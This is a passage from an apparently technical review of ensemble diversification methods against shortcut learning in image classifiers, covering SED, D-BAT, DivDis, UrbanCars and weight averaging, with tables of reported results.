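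When training stops matters. Early on, the model produces many new combinations but poor images. Later it reproduces the training data almost exactly, including the shortcut. Scimeca and colleagues stopped in between, generated 3,000 images and trained 100 ResNet-18s to disagree on them. They tried five measures of disagreement. For each dataset, the table shows the one that led most members away from the shortcut, with the accuracy that went with it:

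| Dataset and shortcut | Members that left the shortcut, real images | Members that left it, generated images | Ordinary accuracy without disagreement | Ordinary accuracy with generated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured shapes, colour | 16% | 11% | 100% | 78–79% |
| UTKFace portraits, ethnicity | 38% | 23% | 92.0% | 81.6% |
| CelebA, pale skin | 14% | 9% | 85.7% | 65.0% |

Generated images therefore worked less well than real ones by this count, and most members kept the shortcut with both kinds. The count is also lenient, because a member counts as having left the shortcut if it scores highest on the test for some other feature, even if that score is low. The ensembles' accuracy on the other features rose by between 0.5 and 8 points on average. The results show that a dataset with a perfect shortcut can yield useful conflict images without further data collection, but ordinary accuracy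 fell considerably.

### Hard training examples at ImageNet scale

Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, do without OOD images altogether. Their method, SED, applies D-BAT's disagreement term to the training images and gives image $n$ the weight

$$a_n = \frac{\ell_n}{\bar\ell^{\,2}},$$

where $\ell_n$ is the ensemble's loss on that image and $\bar\ell$ is the average loss in the batch. Hard images get more weight than easy ones in the same batch. Dividing by the square keeps the overall push weak early in training, when the ensemble gets almost everything wrong. At an average loss of 2, for instance, the average weight is 0.5, and at an average loss of 0.5 it is 2. To save computation, SED compares one random pair of members per batch and trains only the last two layers of a pretrained network.

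On ImageNet-R, a collection of artistic renditions, a single network scored 44.7%. An ensemble of five members with varied training settings scored 46.5%, and one of five SED members scored 48.7%. With fifty members, the ensemble with varied settings scored 48.5% and the SED ensemble scored 53.8%. In-distribution accuracy stayed at about 85%. With five members, D-BAT (45.2%) and DivDis (41.8%) did worse than both other ensembles, although they had used unlabelled images from ImageNet-R.

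Rubinstein and colleagues also use the members' disagreement to detect OOD images. Their score adds up, over all classes, the highest probability that any member gives to the class. It is 1 if five members are certain of the same class and 5 if they are certain of five different ones. The table gives the AUROC for ensembles of five:

| Ensemble and score | Light corruption | Strong corruption | iNaturalist | OpenImages |
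|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network, highest probability | 0.615 | 0.833 | 0.958 | 0.909 |
| Varied settings, highest average probability | 0.642 | 0.861 | 0.969 | 0.923 |
| Different seeds, disagreement score | 0.565 | 0.625 | 0.592 | 0.589 |
| D-BAT, disagreement score | 0.599 | 0.850 | 0.971 | 0.939 |
| SED, disagreement score | 0.681 | 0.894 | 0.977 | 0.941 |

Disagreement was a poor signal when members differed only in their seeds, as in the earlier benchmarks, but a good one when they were trained to disagree. However, the SED figures come from two separately tuned ensembles. The ensemble for new classes (the last two columns) had an ordinary accuracy of 82.9%, while the one for corrupted images had an accuracy of only 1.0%. The five members of the second ensemble gave five different labels to practically every image, corrupted or not, so it could only be used as a detector alongside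 a working classifier. D-BAT detected new classes almost as well as SED, with an accuracy of 85.2%.

### Disagreement through useless features

A network can satisfy a disagreement term without learning anything useful. If it can distinguish the unlabelled images from the training images, it can apply the usual rule to the training images and reverse its answers on the others. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and they found that large networks, which can make this distinction more easily, need a much smaller weight $\alpha$ on the disagreement term. Their values of $\alpha$ ranged from 1 down to 0.000001.

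Benoit and colleagues prove that even a large and varied set of members may contain none that beats guessing. For example, if the correct label for two test images is A, three members could label them AB, BA and BB. Each pair of members agrees on at most one image, yet no member gets more than one right. The proof extends this to $n$ test images and $2n - 1$ members. Disagreement alone is therefore not enough to ensure an accurate member, and the networks must already be biased towards features that carry over to the new data.

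This inclination comes from the architecture and the pretraining, and the methods were very sensitive to both. On Waterbirds without conflict images and on Office-Home, replacing the best pretrained network with the second best lowered accuracy by 10 to 20 points. ImageNet accuracy did not predict which network would be best. Adding members didn't close the gap. With the second-best network on Waterbirds, D-BAT's worst-group accuracy was 57.1% with anywhere from two to five members, and DivDis's stayed between 48% and 52%. More classifiers did help on the collages, but the collages contain four separate features to find, and Teney and colleagues used a different penalty.

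The choice of network and the choice of unlabelled data also depend on each other. Benoit and colleagues built a CIFAR-10 task with two perfect shortcuts, one that a ResNet-18 tends to learn and one that a simple fully connected network tends to learn. They then applied D-BAT with two sets of unlabelled images:

| Shortcut that is always wrong in the unlabelled images | Fully connected network | ResNet-18 |
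|---|---|---|
| The fully connected network's | 89.2% | 56.7% |
| The ResNet's | 55.4% | 77.0% |

In each set, the other shortcut was right half the time. D-BAT worked only when the unlabelled images consistently contradicted the shortcut that the first member had learned. As one remedy, Benoit and colleagues suggest giving members different architectures and pretraining, so that an ensemble doesn't depend on a single inductive bias.

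### Several shortcuts at once

A member that gives up one shortcut may take up another. Li, Evtimov and colleagues, in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, built a dataset called UrbanCars to study this. The task is to tell city cars from country cars. The background and an object beside the car, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, each match the label in 95% of the training images, and both conflict with it in only 0.25%. The table shows how many points accuracy falls below its ordinary level when one or both are misleading:

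| Training method | Background misleading | Object misleading | Both misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO, background labels only | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO, object labels only | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Group DRO, both sets of labels | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 2.1 | 2.7 | 5.9 |

Li and colleagues found that correcting for one shortcut made networks rely more on the other. They didn't test D-BAT or DivDis, but the same thing could happen with those methods. A second member can disagree with a background-based one by relying on the co-occurring object, in which case neither uses the car itself to classify the image.

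Last Layer Ensemble trains one final layer for each known shortcut, on images in which that shortcut has been altered, and another on unaltered images. A separate classifier estimates which kind of change a test image shows and weights the layers accordingly. The ensemble members differ by design, so the method needs no disagreement term, but it requires a list of the shortcuts.

Such a list can easily be incomplete. Li and colleagues found that ImageNet networks use a watermark in Chinese characters to predict the class "carton". Adding a similar watermark to every test image cut a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. Carton images in a web collection used to train versions of CLIP also carry such watermarks, so gathering more unlabelled images from the web would not necessarily break this shortcut.

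### Choosing a member

Even if one member has learned the core feature, the training data are not enough to identify that member, because every member fits them. Teney and colleagues regard this as unavoidable. For example, the photographs and labels in their activity dataset could equally define a place-recognition task. Their method needs extra information to select a member, but only after training. They see this as an advantage because the information can then take any form, such as a few labelled OOD images, a test with altered images, or an expert's view of which parts of an image each member uses.

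Researchers often report results as if the best member could always be identified. Teney and colleagues and Benoit and colleagues report the member with the best test accuracy, which an engineer could not identify without labelled test data. Pagliardini and colleagues chose members using validation images, but for the planted shortcuts, these were labelled images in which the shortcut was random. An engineer with enough of these images could also train on them.

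DivDis needs little extra information to choose between its heads. On images that joined digits to cars and trucks, one label was enough to find the better head, because the heads disagreed about the image and only one could be right. A heatmap of a single training image also worked, since one head relied on the digit and the other on the vehicle. The company Aligned AI has similarly used the images with the most disagreement to ask people which rule they meant. Using disagreement this way fails if all the members share a shortcut, as does using it as a warning.

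### Averaging instead of choosing

Averaging members with different shortcuts can give better accuracy than choosing a single member, even if none of them avoids shortcuts, as the experiment with coloured patches showed.

A small case of the theoretical model that Lin and colleagues analyse shows by how much. Suppose there are three classes and each network uses two core features and three shortcuts, all equally strong. At test time, each shortcut points to a random class. One network is wrong on 18.5% of the images, counting ties as half wrong. If a second network uses five entirely different features of the same kinds, the average of the two is wrong on only 4.8%. The proportion of shortcuts hasn't changed, but six random shortcuts are less likely than three to outvote the core features. (These percentages are calculated from the model, ignoring its noise.)

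Lin and colleagues averaged the weights of a pretrained CLIP network and a version fine-tuned on ImageNet. On five shifted test sets, the averaged network correctly classified a substantial number of images that both original networks got wrong. The fine-tuned network tended to be overconfident on these sets and so dominated the average. Fine-tuning it with methods that limit confidence raised accuracy by a mean of about 1.9 points.

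The SED results fit this account. With five members, SED's best single member was no better than the best member of an ensemble with varied settings, but the SED ensemble as a whole did better. On Waterbirds, by contrast, the D-BAT pair scored 87.5%, below the 88.7% of its better member. That task has only two classes, so a member that relies on the background directly opposes one that relies on the bird.
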